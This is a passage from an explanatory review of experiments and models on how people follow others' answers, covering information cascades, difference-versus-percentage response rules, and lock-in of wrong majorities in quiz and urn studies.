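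In the last two experiments, people chose between examining the problem themselves, at a cost, and seeing what others had answered. In some trials, they knew beforehand only that one, three or five others had answered. The more there were, the more often people chose to see their answers. With practice, people chose to see the answers of one or three others less often, but those of five just as often. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the number of others had a stronger effect here because people had nothing else to base their choice on.

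These experiments found an effect in the same direction as the quiz did, without its repeated screens. The effect seems weak compared with that of agreement, at least for groups of 12 or fewer, but the experiments didn't test groups as large as the 20 to 50 answers at which the quiz found the strongest pull. Morgan and colleagues also tested whether answering first makes people stubborn, by showing 48 of the 99 people in the apple experiment the others' choices before the pictures. They found no difference in how much people used those choices, but the data would fit anything from a 39% fall in the odds to a 63% rise.

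### Seeing only the previous choice

At the other extreme, people see only one earlier choice. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Observational learning under imperfect information*, worked out how perfect reasoners would behave in this situation. Çelen and Kariv (2005), in *An experimental test of observational learning under imperfect information*, put real players in it.

In the experiment, eight players each had a private number between −10 and 10 and took turns betting on whether the sum of all eight was positive (A) or negative (B). A correct bet earned $2. Each player saw only the previous player's bet. Before she learned her own number, she named a cutoff, and the computer bet A for her if her number was above it and B if it was below. The cutoff measures how strongly the previous bet pulled her, which a plain answer of A or B would not.

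The second player should infer from the first player's bet on A that his number was positive. Positive numbers average 5, so her cutoff should be −5, and she should bet A unless her own number is lower. The third player's cutoff should be lower still, at −6.25, because the second player's bet also gives some information about the first player's number. By the eighth player the cutoff should be −8.2, so she should bet A for 91% of the numbers she might have. The pull of the previous bet should therefore grow along the queue, even though each player sees only one, because that bet can partly reflect the bets before it.

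Real players responded to the previous bet much less than they should have. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, report that it moved the average cutoff by only about 1.2, instead of between 5 and 8.2. Of the cutoffs, 44.2% favoured the previous player's bet, 16.6% were exactly zero, and 39.2% favoured the opposite bet. Çelen and Kariv found that people imitated much less often than in their earlier experiment, where players saw the whole history, and less often than the theory predicts. Responses varied widely. When players agreed with the previous bet, they moved their cutoffs by about as much as they should have, but when they disagreed, they often moved them a long way in the other direction.

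It is hard to assign a fixed strength to a single earlier answer, because people follow advice more readily than they follow a bet. In another version of the game, players saw advice, A or B, from the previous player instead of her bet, and she earned an extra $1 if the next player bet correctly. Advice should carry the same information as a bet, since a player who wants the next one to win should recommend what she did herself, and players' advice differed from their own bet only 15.8% of the time. Yet 74.1% of cutoffs favoured the advice, compared with 44.2% for the bet, and the average shift in the cutoff rose from about 1.2 to 3.6. Çelen and colleagues also ran a version in which players saw their own number before they bet, in case the cutoffs had made bets look less trustworthy than advice. People were still more willing to follow advice.

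## Do people respond to the difference in counts or to the percentage?

Counts of 6 to 4 and 51 to 49 both put one option two answers ahead, but that option's share is 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. Someone who responds to the difference should be influenced equally by both. Someone who responds to the percentage should be influenced somewhat by 6 to 4 and hardly at all by 51 to 49. That person should also respond to 60 to 40 the same way as to 6 to 4. Experiments that show people only the previous choice can't distinguish these two responses, because one earlier answer always gives a lead of one and a share of 100%.

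### A rule that counts the lead

For a perfect reasoner who sees independent clues of equal quality, only the difference in counts matters. Eguíluz and colleagues used this principle to build a rule for how quiz respondents answer, and fitted it to the answers from the 2010 and 2011 quizzes.

Let A be the correct option. A student credits each earlier answer with a reliability c, the chance that it is right, and treats it as she would a private clue with that accuracy. Each answer for A multiplies her odds on A by c/(1 − c), and each answer for B divides them by the same amount. Write b for her odds against A before she sees the counts, and s for (1 − c)/c. After she sees the counts, her odds against A are b multiplied by s once for every answer by which A leads, so

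P(A) = 1 / (1 + b · s^(nA − nB)).

When the counts are tied, her odds equal her starting odds. If c is one half, s equals 1 and the counts never change her odds. The smaller s is, the more each answer changes them.

The formula describes a student's belief, but the quiz recorded choices, so Eguíluz and colleagues assume that people choose each option with a probability equal to their confidence in it. A student who is 75% sure of A would then choose B one time in four, whereas a perfect reasoner would always choose A.

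The best fit had b = 0.81 and s = 0.75 for the 2010 quiz, and b = 0.82 and s = 0.87 for the 2011 quiz.

| Lead of the correct option | Chance of a correct answer, 2010 fit | Chance of a correct answer, 2011 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 behind | 8% | 26% |
| 3 behind | 34% | 45% |
| Tie | 55% | 55% |
| 3 ahead | 75% | 65% |
| 9 ahead | 94% | 81% |

Since c = 1/(1 + s), students treated each earlier answer as about 57% reliable in 2010 and about 53% in 2011. Eguíluz and colleagues put c for humans between 0.56 and 0.59, which fits the 2010 quiz but not the 2011 one. They compare this range with values of about 0.7 and 0.62 from experiments on fish that chose between two hiding places or two arms of a maze. They suggest that people may respond less to others than fish do, or that the difference in tasks may explain the gap.

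A reliability of 53% to 57% is slightly lower than the earlier answers justified. Mori and colleagues' published score distributions imply that students answering alone were right about 60% of the time in 2010 and 58% in 2011. Most of the answers shown on the screens came from people who had seen counts themselves, which is a reason to give each answer a little less weight.

The change in s, the pull per answer, between the two quizzes gives some reason to doubt a rule based only on the lead. If people respond to percentages, a lead of three should move them a lot at 4 to 1 and very little at 12 to 9, so the rule would need a smaller s to fit longer histories. The longest fixed history was 9 answers in 2010 and 21 in 2011, and s was smaller in 2011. The students and the procedure also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

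### Testing the percentage

Eguíluz and colleagues call the percentage hypothesis Weber's law, after the finding in perception research that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. If it holds, the chance of choosing A depends only on A's share of the earlier answers. They plotted the chance of a correct answer against the share of earlier answers that were correct, with a separate curve for each number of answers shown. Under Weber's law, all the curves should coincide.

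Eguíluz and colleagues fitted a straight line to each curve and found that the slope rose with the history length r, then seemed to level off. They conclude that the percentage hypothesis fails for the history lengths in the quizzes but might hold for longer ones.

The rising slope is good evidence against a pure percentage rule. The levelling off is weaker evidence for a percentage rule at long histories, because a rule based on the difference would also produce it. With the 2011 values of b and s and equal weight on every possible split, the difference rule implies slopes of 0.07 at r = 1, 0.33 at r = 5, 0.67 at r = 11 and 1.04 at r = 21, so each extra answer adds less to the slope than the one before. The slope has to level off eventually because a straight line fitted to an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 can't be steeper than about 1.5, however sharp the S becomes.

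### Why a sensible person might use both

The difference in counts is enough only if the student knows how reliable the earlier answers are. If she doesn't, she can also learn something about their reliability from the percentage. Splits of 51 to 49 and 6 to 4 both have a difference of two, but the first suggests that nobody has much idea, while the second leaves open the possibility that most people do.

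If she starts with even odds between the two options and thinks c is equally likely to be any value from 50% to 100%, she has to average over all those values.

| Counts for and against A | Chance that A is right if c is known to be 57% | Chance that A is right if c could be anything from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 64% | 73% |
| 51 to 49 | 64% | 58% |
| 60 to 40 | 99.7% | 98% |

Someone unsure how reliable the others are should find 6 to 4 more convincing than 51 to 49, and 60 to 40 more convincing than either, because both the percentage and the number of answers matter. If later people copied earlier answers, a 60 to 40 split justifies much less than 98% confidence.

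### Six formulas compared

Eguíluz and colleagues also fitted five other formulas, most of them from studies of how fish, ants and monkeys choose between two options. They measured each formula's error as the root mean squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of correct answers. An error of 0.042 means the predictions were typically off by about four percentage points. The last column of the table applies the 2011 fits to a history far longer than 21 answers, with 60 people for the correct option and 40 against.

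| Rule | Error, 2010 | Error, 2011 | Chance of choosing the correct option at 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a person's own view and the percentage | 0.035 | 0.046 | 60% |
| Difference, with starting odds b (the Bayesian rule) | 0.042 | 0.059 | 95% |
| Each option's appeal rises with its own count, then levels off | 0.054 | 0.054 | 50% |
| Ratio of the counts, after adding a constant to each, raised to a power | 0.054 | 0.053 | 64% |
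| Lead divided by the total plus a constant | 0.056 | 0.057 | 61% |
| Difference, with even starting odds | 0.061 | 0.070 | 94% |

The Bayesian rule came second in 2010 and fifth in 2011. The rule that fitted best in both years came from a study of group movement in capuchin monkeys:

P(A) = (d + e · nA) / (1 + e · (nA + nB)),

where d is the chance that a person chooses A before seeing any counts and e is the weight of each earlier answer. The person's own view has a weight of 1. In 2010, e was 0.41, so a student's own view counted for as much as 2.4 earlier answers. In 2011, e was 0.35 and her own view counted for as much as 2.9.

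This rule uses the percentage and gives it more weight as the history grows. With the 2011 values, the earlier answers make up 26% of the average at r = 1, 64% at r = 5, 79% at r = 11 and 88% at r = 21. These numbers are also the slopes of the lines relating the chance of choosing A to A's share of the earlier answers, so the slope rises with r and levels off, as Eguíluz and colleagues found. For long histories, people choose each option in proportion to its share.

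Eguíluz and colleagues prefer their own rule even though it fits less well, because they derived it from a way of reasoning, while some of its rivals, including this one, were proposed only as curves that fit. This argument is weaker for the averaging rule, which also has a simple derivation. A Bayesian would use it to estimate the share of people who choose A if she counted her own view as a few answers she had already seen. Its weakness is that the share of people who choose A isn't the chance that A is right. A student who thinks 60% of people favour A should choose A every time if she has nothing else to go on.

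The ranking of the formulas by error is clear but not decisive. The errors of the averaging rule and the Bayesian rule differ by 0.7 percentage points in 2010 and 1.3 in 2011. Every split counted equally in the fit, including rare ones, and a share based on 100 answers has a sampling error of about five points. Eguíluz and colleagues also tested the formulas on the same data they used to fit them.

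The two rules give very different predictions for longer histories. When 60 people out of 100 have chosen the correct option, the averaging rule predicts that the next person will choose it 60% of the time, while the Bayesian rule predicts 95% with the 2011 values and 99.7% with the 2010 values. If the 60 chose the wrong option, the Bayesian rule predicts that the next person will be right at most 7% of the time, and the averaging rule predicts 41%. A group that follows the Bayesian rule will therefore turn a modest lead into near unanimity, while one that follows the averaging rule will roughly preserve it. Eguíluz and colleagues say that data with larger r would help to decide between the models.

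### What the fits leave out

Eguíluz and colleagues point out that their rule treats all respondents as alike, though only some know the answer. This matters most when the wrong option is far ahead, because the predicted share of correct answers falls towards zero as that lead grows, while students who know the answer will still choose it. A rule for only the students who follow the counts might be quite different.

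They also note that the answers on the screen come from the most recent people in a fixed queue, so they are not a random sample of what people think. A student's own earlier answers may also have influenced her.

Pooling the questions can also make the counts appear to have a strong pull when they have none. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with 80% of students right, half are hard, with 40% right, and nobody pays attention to the counts. If eight of the last nine answers were correct, the question is almost certainly easy, so the next student will be right about 80% of the time. If only two were correct, she will be right about 40% of the time. Eguíluz and colleagues reduce this problem by also fitting b and s to each question separately. The answers then fall roughly on one curve, but each fit uses far fewer answers and the values vary widely between questions. For some questions,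 b was above 1, so students started out more likely to be wrong than right.

### Later tests with invented or longer counts

Experimenters can avoid the mix of easy and hard questions by inventing the counts. Morgan and colleagues did this for most trials in St Andrews, and three of their splits, 4 to 0, 6 to 2 and 8 to 4, have the same lead of four. A difference rule predicts the same effect from all three, but agreement mattered far more than the number of others. If the odds of switching rose steadily, by a factor of twelve, from an even split to unanimity, they were about five times as high at 4 to 0 as at 8 to 4. This is the clearest evidence against a pure difference rule for groups of 12 or fewer.

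The number of people can still matter by changing how strongly the percentage affects choices. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* tested this in an experiment where players had to coordinate but were each paid more for one of the options. Players were more likely to abandon their better-paid option when a larger share of the choices they saw went the other way. The number of choices they saw had a small effect of its own, and its interaction with the share was much clearer. An averaging rule predicts such an interaction. However, the players wanted to match each other and there was no right answer, so their reasons for following may differ from those of quiz respondents.

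Reich, Mahr and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Ingroup vs. Outgroup Members' Behavior on Charity Preference*, directly compared several ways people might read counts. They showed 39 people how many members of their own group and of another group had supported each of two charities, then modelled which charity people chose and how long they took. A model based on percentages fit best, and the plain difference in counts was not among the three best models. However, the top two models were effectively tied, scoring 271.86 and 271.95 on a scale where lower is better, and a preference between charities can't be correct or incorrect.

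People can badly misjudge even a small lead, as another experiment shows. In *Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity*, control participants, who received no real brain stimulation, answered alone and then saw what others had chosen. They sided with the majority in 14% of responses when the others' answers led by one against their own, and in 56% when the lead was three. Participants believed they were about 55% accurate. At that accuracy, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the majority is right at 50% for a lead of one and 60% for a lead of three, so their responses look close to Bayesian at a lead of three. But they were actually right 80% of the time, and if the others were equally accurate, a lead of three against them was right 94% of the time.

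Experiments that varied the number of informants have given mixed results. In their review, Mercier and Morin find that people usually follow larger groups more when they answer in private and the answers can be right or wrong. They attribute some of the exceptions to tasks so hard that people copied even one person, or to participants whose own views were so strong that they ignored everybody. Researchers disagree about the shape of the response to percentages. Some expect majorities to have more influence than their share, which gives an S-shaped curve, and others expect minorities to, which gives an inverted S. Mercier and Morin find no decisive evidence that either curve fits better than a straight line.

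### Or do people just look at which option is ahead?

People might notice only which option leads and ignore both the difference and the percentage. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a reanalysis of three large experiments on two-option choices. Two of the experiments showed people the number of earlier choices for each option. In the first, people answered seven questions, mostly about taste, such as which of two pieces of art they liked more. Each question received about 530 answers in one run and 3,500 in another. In the second, people answered 30 factual questions in separate runs of 15 or 100 people.

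Gelastopoulos and colleagues grouped answers by the share of earlier people who had chosen an option, in steps of ten percentage points. The chance of choosing that option changed fairly little across most of the range but often jumped when the share passed 50%. In the taste experiment, the jump was between 5.5 and 17 points for four of the seven questions. In the factual experiment, it exceeded 15 points for 8 of the 28 questions with enough data, though these estimates are noisier. The jump was largest for geometry, which requires expertise, and smaller for visual puzzles, which don't. The researchers suggest that some people simply follow the majority when they are unsure.

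A fixed difference rule that applies to everyone can't explain these long runs. With the values fitted to the 2011 quiz, the next person would be almost certain to choose the leading option at 300 to 200. In the taste experiment, most people evidently followed their own preferences regardless of the counts.

The people who do follow could still be responding to the difference in counts, despite the jump at 50%. A lead changes sign at exactly 50%, and in a run of several hundred answers even a share of 55% is a lead of dozens. Followers who count the lead would therefore switch almost as abruptly as those who only notice which option is ahead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues rule out rules that require a fixed number of people to have chosen an option, since 50% corresponds to a different number in each history, but a lead of zero corresponds to 50% in every history. They also group shares in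 steps of ten points, which puts 51 to 49 in the same group as 59 to 41. Someone who looks only at which option is ahead would respond equally to both, but someone who counts the lead would respond much more strongly to 59 to 41.

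## Can a crowd stay stuck on the wrong answer?

In the basic cascade model, a crowd that settles on the wrong answer stays there, because nobody has a clue strong enough to justify switching. But some real players follow their own ball even against a lead of two or more, which gives later players new information. Anderson and Holt's sequences were too short to show whether this can correct a crowd, because they had only six players, and it takes at least six guesses for one cascade to form and a cascade on the other urn to replace it.

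### Cascades that break and re-form

For *Self-correcting information cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the urn game at two Californian universities with sequences of 20 or 40 players. They set q at 5/9 in some sessions and 6/9 in others, and collected 322 sequences. Every guess appeared on all the screens at once, so players could see the order of the guesses as well as the totals. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

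Goeree and colleagues identified cascades by keeping a running balance for each sequence of guesses. A guess of A adds one and a guess of B subtracts one, until the balance reaches +2 or −2 and a cascade begins. Guesses that follow the cascade leave the balance unchanged, since in theory they add no information. A guess against the cascade breaks it and moves the balance one step back towards zero. In the sequence A, A, B, B, B, B, the balance goes 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third guess breaks a cascade on A and the sixth starts a cascade on B.

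| | q = 5/9, 20 players | q = 5/9, 40 players | q = 6/9, 20 players | q = 6/9, 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 116 | 56 | 90 | 60 |
| Sequences whose first cascade never broke | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Cascades per sequence | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average length of a cascade, in guesses | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

Perfect reasoners would have produced one cascade per sequence, lasting about 17 guesses in the shorter sequences and 37 in the longer ones. A cascade formed in every sequence, but only 25 of the 322 (8%) had one that lasted to the end. Better clues made cascades much less likely to break. In one extra session with q = 3/4 and 20 players, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade.

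The count of broken cascades overstates how often people abandoned a herd, because the balance can reach 2 when nobody is copying. If all the players had followed their own ball, the rule would still have recorded cascades, and those on the right urn would have lasted an average of 1.25 guesses at q = 5/9 and 2 guesses at q = 6/9. The actual cascades lasted longer, so players did follow each other, but at q = 5/9 the difference was only about one guess.

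The record of who broke the cascades is better evidence. Rogers, one of the experimenters, counts 1,081 breaks in the thesis *Learning and Status in Social Networks* (2006), 898 of them by players whose own ball contradicted the cascade. Those players broke the cascade 37% of the time, compared with 6% for players whose ball agreed with it. A break also made the next player more willing to leave. After one break, 56% of the next players with a contrary ball also broke away, while 90% of those whose ball agreed with the cascade returned to it.

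Most wrong cascades that broke re-formed on the same wrong urn. The next cascade was on the right urn in only 66 of 369 cases (18%). Changes from the right urn to the wrong one were rarer (39 of 637 cases, or 6%), so a change of urn was usually a correction. The share of crowds in a wrong cascade fell from 35% at the first cascade to 27% at the end of the sequence.

### How mistakes can help a crowd learn

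Goeree and colleagues explain these patterns with a quantal response equilibrium. In this model people make mistakes, make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, and allow for the mistakes of others. If a player thinks A is right with probability π, she guesses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π))).

At λ = 0, a player picks either answer with equal probability, and as λ grows, her choices approach those of a perfect reasoner. The best estimate of λ across all four versions of the game was about 6.1.

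Suppose q = 2/3 and the earlier guesses put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of A. A player who draws a "b" ball thinks A is right with probability 2/3, and under the formula she has an 11.5% chance of guessing B. A player who draws an "a" ball has a 0.8% chance of guessing B. The share of players who break the cascade by guessing B is therefore 4.4% if the urn is A and 8.0% if it is B.

A break is thus nearly twice as likely when the crowd is wrong, so each break divides the odds on A by 1.8. A "b" ball that everyone could see would divide them by 2. Each player who joins the cascade multiplies the odds by only 1.04. If these rates held for 100 guesses, the odds on A would fall by a factor of about 3.4 if A were wrong and rise by a factor of about 2.8 if it were right.

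Goeree and colleagues prove that in this model the group's belief always reaches the truth eventually, for any q above one half. In the basic model, only orchestra players, who have very strong clues, could break a wrong run. Here ordinary players can do it, because the ball always has some effect on the guess, so the next player can learn something from every guess. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers reach a similar conclusion for people who also have private tastes for one option or another, although the group's belief can rise and fall along the way.

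The result depends on people making fewer mistakes when they have more to lose. Rogers considers players who slip at random 5% of the time, regardless of their ball. If one of them breaks a cascade, the others should conclude that she slipped, so they learn nothing about her ball from her guess. The crowd's confidence then never rises above 78% at q = 6/9, and a wrong cascade continues, interrupted only by occasional slips. But in the experiment, players whose balls contradicted the cascade broke it six times as often as the others, which would not happen if slips were random.

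When the evidence was exactly balanced, 85% of players followed their own ball, but the formula predicts that half would. Goeree and colleagues therefore adjusted the formula so that players could count their own ball as more than one clue, and estimated its weight at between 1.7 and 3.0 clues, depending on the version of the game. With these weights, players contradict their ball only once the true odds against it pass a threshold between 1.3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which is close to the thresholds from the pooled urn games.

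The experiment shows directly that cascades break and that reversals mostly go from the wrong answer to the right one. The claim that the truth always prevails comes from the model. It is a theorem about infinitely many guesses, so a sequence of 40 cannot confirm it. Another model, in which some players guess at random, some follow their own ball and others reason one or more steps further, fitted the guesses about as well as the basic noisy-choice formula.

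### How a wrong majority can sustain itself

Physicists studying the same problem have concluded that a crowd can get stuck permanently. They start from the response function, which is the probability that the next person chooses an option given the share of earlier people who chose it.

Their model is a variation on the Pólya urn, which Hino and colleagues describe. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its own colour more likely next time, and the share of red balls can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first draw never loses its influence, because its correlation with every later draw is 1/3, however distant. In a nonlinear Pólya urn, the chance of drawing red can be any function of the share of red balls. The economist Brian Arthur used such an urn to explain lock-in, in which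 a technology or product takes over a market because early buyers happened to choose it, even if it is not the best.

In the quiz, a share 1 − h of respondents know the answer, and the rest follow the counts. With the tanh curve that Mori and colleagues fitted to the herders in 2011, the chance that the next person is right, when a share x of the earlier answers were right, is

f(x) = (1 − h) + h · ½ [0.761 · tanh(3.8(x − ½)) + 1].

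The share of correct answers tends to rise when f(x) is greater than x, because the next person is then more likely to be right than the people before her were, and it tends to fall when f(x) is smaller than x. The share can therefore settle only where f(x) = x, which we can call a resting point.

| Share of earlier answers that were right | Chance the next person is right, h = 80% | Chance the next person is right, h = 97% |
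|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 18% |
| 20% | 35% | 21% |
| 30% | 40% | 28% |
| 40% | 49% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 85% | 82% |
| 90% | 88% | 85% |

When 80% of people are herders, the chance in the middle column is higher than the share in the first column in every row except the last. A crowd that starts with mostly wrong answers therefore recovers, and the share of correct answers settles at about 87% wherever it starts.

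When 97% of people are herders, the share of correct answers can settle at about 83% or about 23%. f(x) also equals x at about 46%, but this point is unstable. Just above it, the next person is more likely to be right than the crowd so far, so the share climbs towards 83%, and just below it the share sinks towards 23%. A crowd that starts evenly split is above the unstable point, so it tends to drift towards the right answer. But a few wrong answers at the start can take the share below 46%, and the 3% of people who know the answer are too few to bring it back.

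As h rises, the curve sinks until it touches the line f(x) = x at a share of about 35%, where the number of resting points changes from one to two. With the numbers above, this happens at h = 93.4%. Mori and colleagues got the same figure by calculating the model's behaviour for crowds of up to a million people.

A wrong majority below this threshold eventually ends, but it can last a very long time because each answer moves the share of correct answers less than the one before. Suppose that h is 80% and 15 of the first 50 people were right. The next person is right 40% of the time, which raises the share by an average of 0.2 percentage points. After 5,000 answers, the same 10-point gap would raise it by only 0.002 points. If we follow the average change and ignore luck, the crowd needs about 420 answers to get from 30% correct to 50%. With h at 90%, still below the threshold, it needs about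 48,000. Someone who saw only the first 50 or 60 answers could not tell either crowd from one that was permanently stuck.

### Did the quiz crowds lock in?

Mori and colleagues looked for lock-in on the hardest questions. In 2011, 16 of the 43 runs with an estimated h near 97% ended with a wrong majority. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because when almost everyone is guessing, the majority will often be wrong by luck alone. So they also examined the spread between runs, meaning how much the share of correct answers so far differs from one run to another.

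If people answer independently, the variance between runs in the share of yes answers falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of answers. When people follow each other, it falls more slowly, as t^(−γ) with γ below 1. If a crowd can settle at either of two shares, the variance stops falling and γ is 0.

Mori and colleagues grouped the runs by h and measured the exponent γ from the 20th answer onwards. In 2011, γ fell from 1.43 for the easiest group they plotted, where h averaged 42%, to 0.09 for the hardest. In the 2010 quiz, the values were 1.53 and 0.09. When γ is 1, doubling the number of answers halves the variance. When γ is 0.09, doubling the number of answers cuts the variance by only 6%, and halving the variance would take over 2,000 times as many answers. In the further session, γ was close to 1 for groups with h around 40% and 60%, lower at 78%, and −0.02 at 97%, where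 the runs stopped converging.

We would expect this if the hardest questions were close to lock-in or beyond it, but a small exponent has other possible explanations. The long-run theory doesn't allow exponents above 1, so runs of 31 to 52 answers, which gave values of 1.43 and 1.53, are probably too short to measure the long-run rate. The questions in a group also don't all have the same h. Two questions with different numbers of informed respondents settle at different shares, so the variance between them would stay above zero even if neither crowd locked in.

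The estimate of h is also least reliable for these questions. When nearly everyone is guessing, chance variation in the 50 or so solitary answers typically shifts the estimate by 14 percentage points. Some runs in the hardest group probably had a true h well below 97%, because questions with a lower h were more common and a few would land in this group by chance.

The estimated threshold isn't stable either. In the 2012 paper it was 93.4%. In the 2013 paper, Mori and colleagues put it at 86.0% for the further session and 86.5% for the 2011 quiz. The 86.5% and 93.4% estimates come from the same students, so the seven-point gap between them is almost entirely due to the analysis. For the 2013 paper, Mori and colleagues replaced the tanh curve with straight lines between the measured points and dropped three more runs. The threshold depends on how herders respond when the counts are nearly even,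 where Mori and colleagues say the errors are large.

Whether a crowd can stay stuck also depends on how herders respond to very large counts, which no quiz measured. The model assumes that the curve stops changing after about 20 answers. The rules compared in the previous section imply different behaviour for long histories, and each gives a different threshold.

| How herders respond to a very long history | Share of herders above which a crowd can lock in |
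|---|---|
| They choose each option in proportion to its share | Never, as long as anyone knows the answer |
| They follow the tanh curve fitted to the 2011 quiz | 93.4% |
| They follow straight lines between the measured points | 86.0% to 86.5% |
| They join whichever option is ahead 88% of the time, however small its lead | 57% |
| They always join whichever option is ahead | 50% |

The first row follows from the averaging rule in the capuchin study. Since herders of this kind preserve a majority without enlarging it, even a few informed respondents will eventually move the whole crowd to the right answer. In the fourth row, the fitted ceiling is still 88%, but herders react to any lead, however small, as they would if they responded to the difference between the counts. Whether a crowd can stay stuck therefore depends largely on whether people respond to differences or percentages, which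 is still unsettled.

The last row is the simplest case, and *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* studied it first. In this case, a share h of people always join the majority and the rest follow a private clue that is right with probability q. *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn* (2020) shows that the share of correct answers settles at either (1 − h)q + h or (1 − h)q. The second value is below one half, meaning the majority is wrong, when h is above 1 − 1/(2q). The less accurate the private clues are, the lower this threshold is. It is 50% when the clues are always right, but only 25% when q = 2/3.

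### The urn test with counts

Urn experiments avoid the problem of estimating who knows the answer. Hino and colleagues ran an urn game in which students saw counts of earlier guesses but not their order. The experimenters told students the correct answer after each guess. They ran 200 sequences at each of the accuracies q = 5/9, 6/9 and 7/9, and 400 at q = 8/9. The sequences averaged 63 people at 5/9 and 6/9, 54 at 7/9 and 60.5 at 8/9.

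Hino and colleagues tested for lock-in by measuring how long the first guess affects later ones. They compared a later person's chance of being right when the first person was right and when the first person was wrong. If the crowd has only one resting point, it ends up there wherever it starts, so the gap between these chances shrinks to zero. If it has two, the first guess affects which one it reaches, and some gap always remains. For perfect reasoners, a gap remains at every q below 1, but the results for real players were different.

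| Signal accuracy q | Lasting gap for perfect reasoners | Gap late in the real sequences | Projection to a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 49 points | About 25 points | A gap remains |
| 6/9 | 40 points | About 25 points | Borderline |
| 7/9 | 26 points | Small | Shrinks towards zero, very slowly |
| 8/9 | 12 points | Small | Shrinks towards zero |

The gaps in the third column are noisy. With 200 sequences, the margin of error on a gap of 25 points is about 14 points either way. The first guess therefore clearly still mattered after 60 people at 5/9 and 6/9, but at 7/9 and 8/9 Hino and colleagues could not tell whether a small gap would last or shrink to zero.

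To simulate longer sequences, the researchers estimated the response function from everyone after the 15th person, by which time the influence of the ball and of the counts had levelled off. At q = 5/9, the curve crosses the line f(x) = x three times, as it does for the quiz with 97% herders, and the simulated crowds gathered around two separate shares. At q = 8/9, it crosses once, and no wrong majorities remained after a million people.

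At 6/9 the curve seems to touch the line without crossing it. When a crowd approaches such a point from below, the gap shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of people. The abstract lists 6/9 as a case of lasting influence, but the main text describes it as subtle and difficult to judge. At 7/9 the curve has just one resting point but passes very close to the line elsewhere. Some simulated crowds still had a wrong majority after a million guesses, so "no lock-in" at 7/9 holds only in a limit that no actual crowd would reach.

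### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Goeree and colleagues conclude that crowds whose clues are right 5/9 of the time will find the truth, while Hino and colleagues conclude that some of these crowds never will. Their data differ less than their conclusions do. In both experiments, early guesses still influenced later ones after several dozen people, particularly when clues were weak. With 40 players and clues of accuracy 5/9, Goeree and colleagues found that only 11% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by a correct one.

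One difference is what the players could see. Suppose six players in a row guess A and the next four guess B. Someone who can see the order watches four people break from A, and on the running balance a cascade on B has already begun. Someone who sees only the counts sees A ahead by 6 to 4, and according to the curve from the 2011 quiz, a herder joins a 60% majority 64% of the time. Counts hide the breaks, which are the main way a crowd with ordinary clues can find out that it is wrong. The 2012 quiz paper offers this explanation.

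A second reason, according to Mori and colleagues, is that each urn player has a clue and so doesn't have to follow the majority, whereas a herder in the quiz has nothing else to go on. This can't be the whole explanation, because every student in Hino and colleagues' experiment had a ball and the crowds at q = 5/9 still appeared to lock in. But a ball that is right five times in nine is not much better than no clue, and the signs of lock-in faded as the balls became more reliable.

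It is still possible to detect a wrong majority from the counts, however. With 97% herders, a crowd settles at about 83% to 17% if it locks in on the right answer and about 77% to 23% if it locks in on the wrong one, because the few who know the answer add to a right majority and take away from a wrong one. Anyone who knew the response function and h could tell the two apart once enough people had answered. The players in Goeree and colleagues' model make this kind of inference, since they know how often others make mistakes and interpret the breaks accordingly. The herders in the physicists' model never do, and treat a 77% majority as good evidence no matter how many people have answered.

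Both long-run conclusions therefore rest on assumptions about behaviour that nobody has observed. Goeree and colleagues assume that people keep interpreting breaks correctly throughout the sequence. Hino and colleagues assume that a response function measured between the 16th and about the 60th person still holds for the millionth. If people who see thousands of answers follow smaller percentage leads, lock-in would be more common than in the simulations. If they become suspicious of a majority that has stopped growing, it would be rarer.

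Hino and colleagues point out that once a crowd has settled, the share of people choosing each answer hardly changes, so a longer sequence gives little information about the rest of the response function. They recommend running more sequences instead, and estimate that establishing a single resting point even at q = 8/9 would take about 1,600, four times as many as they had. They consider this too many for a laboratory but feasible online.

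## Are people who see the counts more accurate than people who answer alone?

Many crowds in the quiz experiments settled on the right answer, and their counts helped students who would otherwise have guessed. Whether counts help overall depends on how often crowds settle on the right answer rather than the wrong one, and on whether we measure the accuracy of the average person or of the majority.

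The quiz suits this comparison because the same students answered each question alone and with counts. Mori and colleagues sorted the runs of answers in a table by the share of students who were right, in bands about ten percentage points wide. The table has no averages, but we can estimate them by assuming that each run's share was at the middle of its band.

### The average student gained but the majority didn't

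By this calculation, students in 2011 were right about 58% of the time when they answered alone, 62% after seeing the last five answers and 66% after seeing all earlier answers. The same calculation gives similar results for the 2010 quiz and for the further session that Mori and colleagues described in 2013.

| Quiz | Average student alone | Average student, last five answers | Average student, all answers | Majority alone | Majority, all answers |
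|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2011 | 58% | 62% | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| Further session | 58% | not tested | 65% | 67% | 66% |

The majority figures are rougher because the tables don't show which side of 50% the near-even runs fell on when students answered alone. I count half of those runs as right.

When students answered alone, the majority answer was right 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the average student. When they saw counts of earlier answers, this gap shrank to about two points or less, because the counts made the average student more accurate but did not change the accuracy of the majority.

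Some of the average student's gain may come from answering repeatedly rather than from seeing the counts, since a student may remember a name on the third attempt. The quiz had no control group that answered repeatedly without seeing counts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

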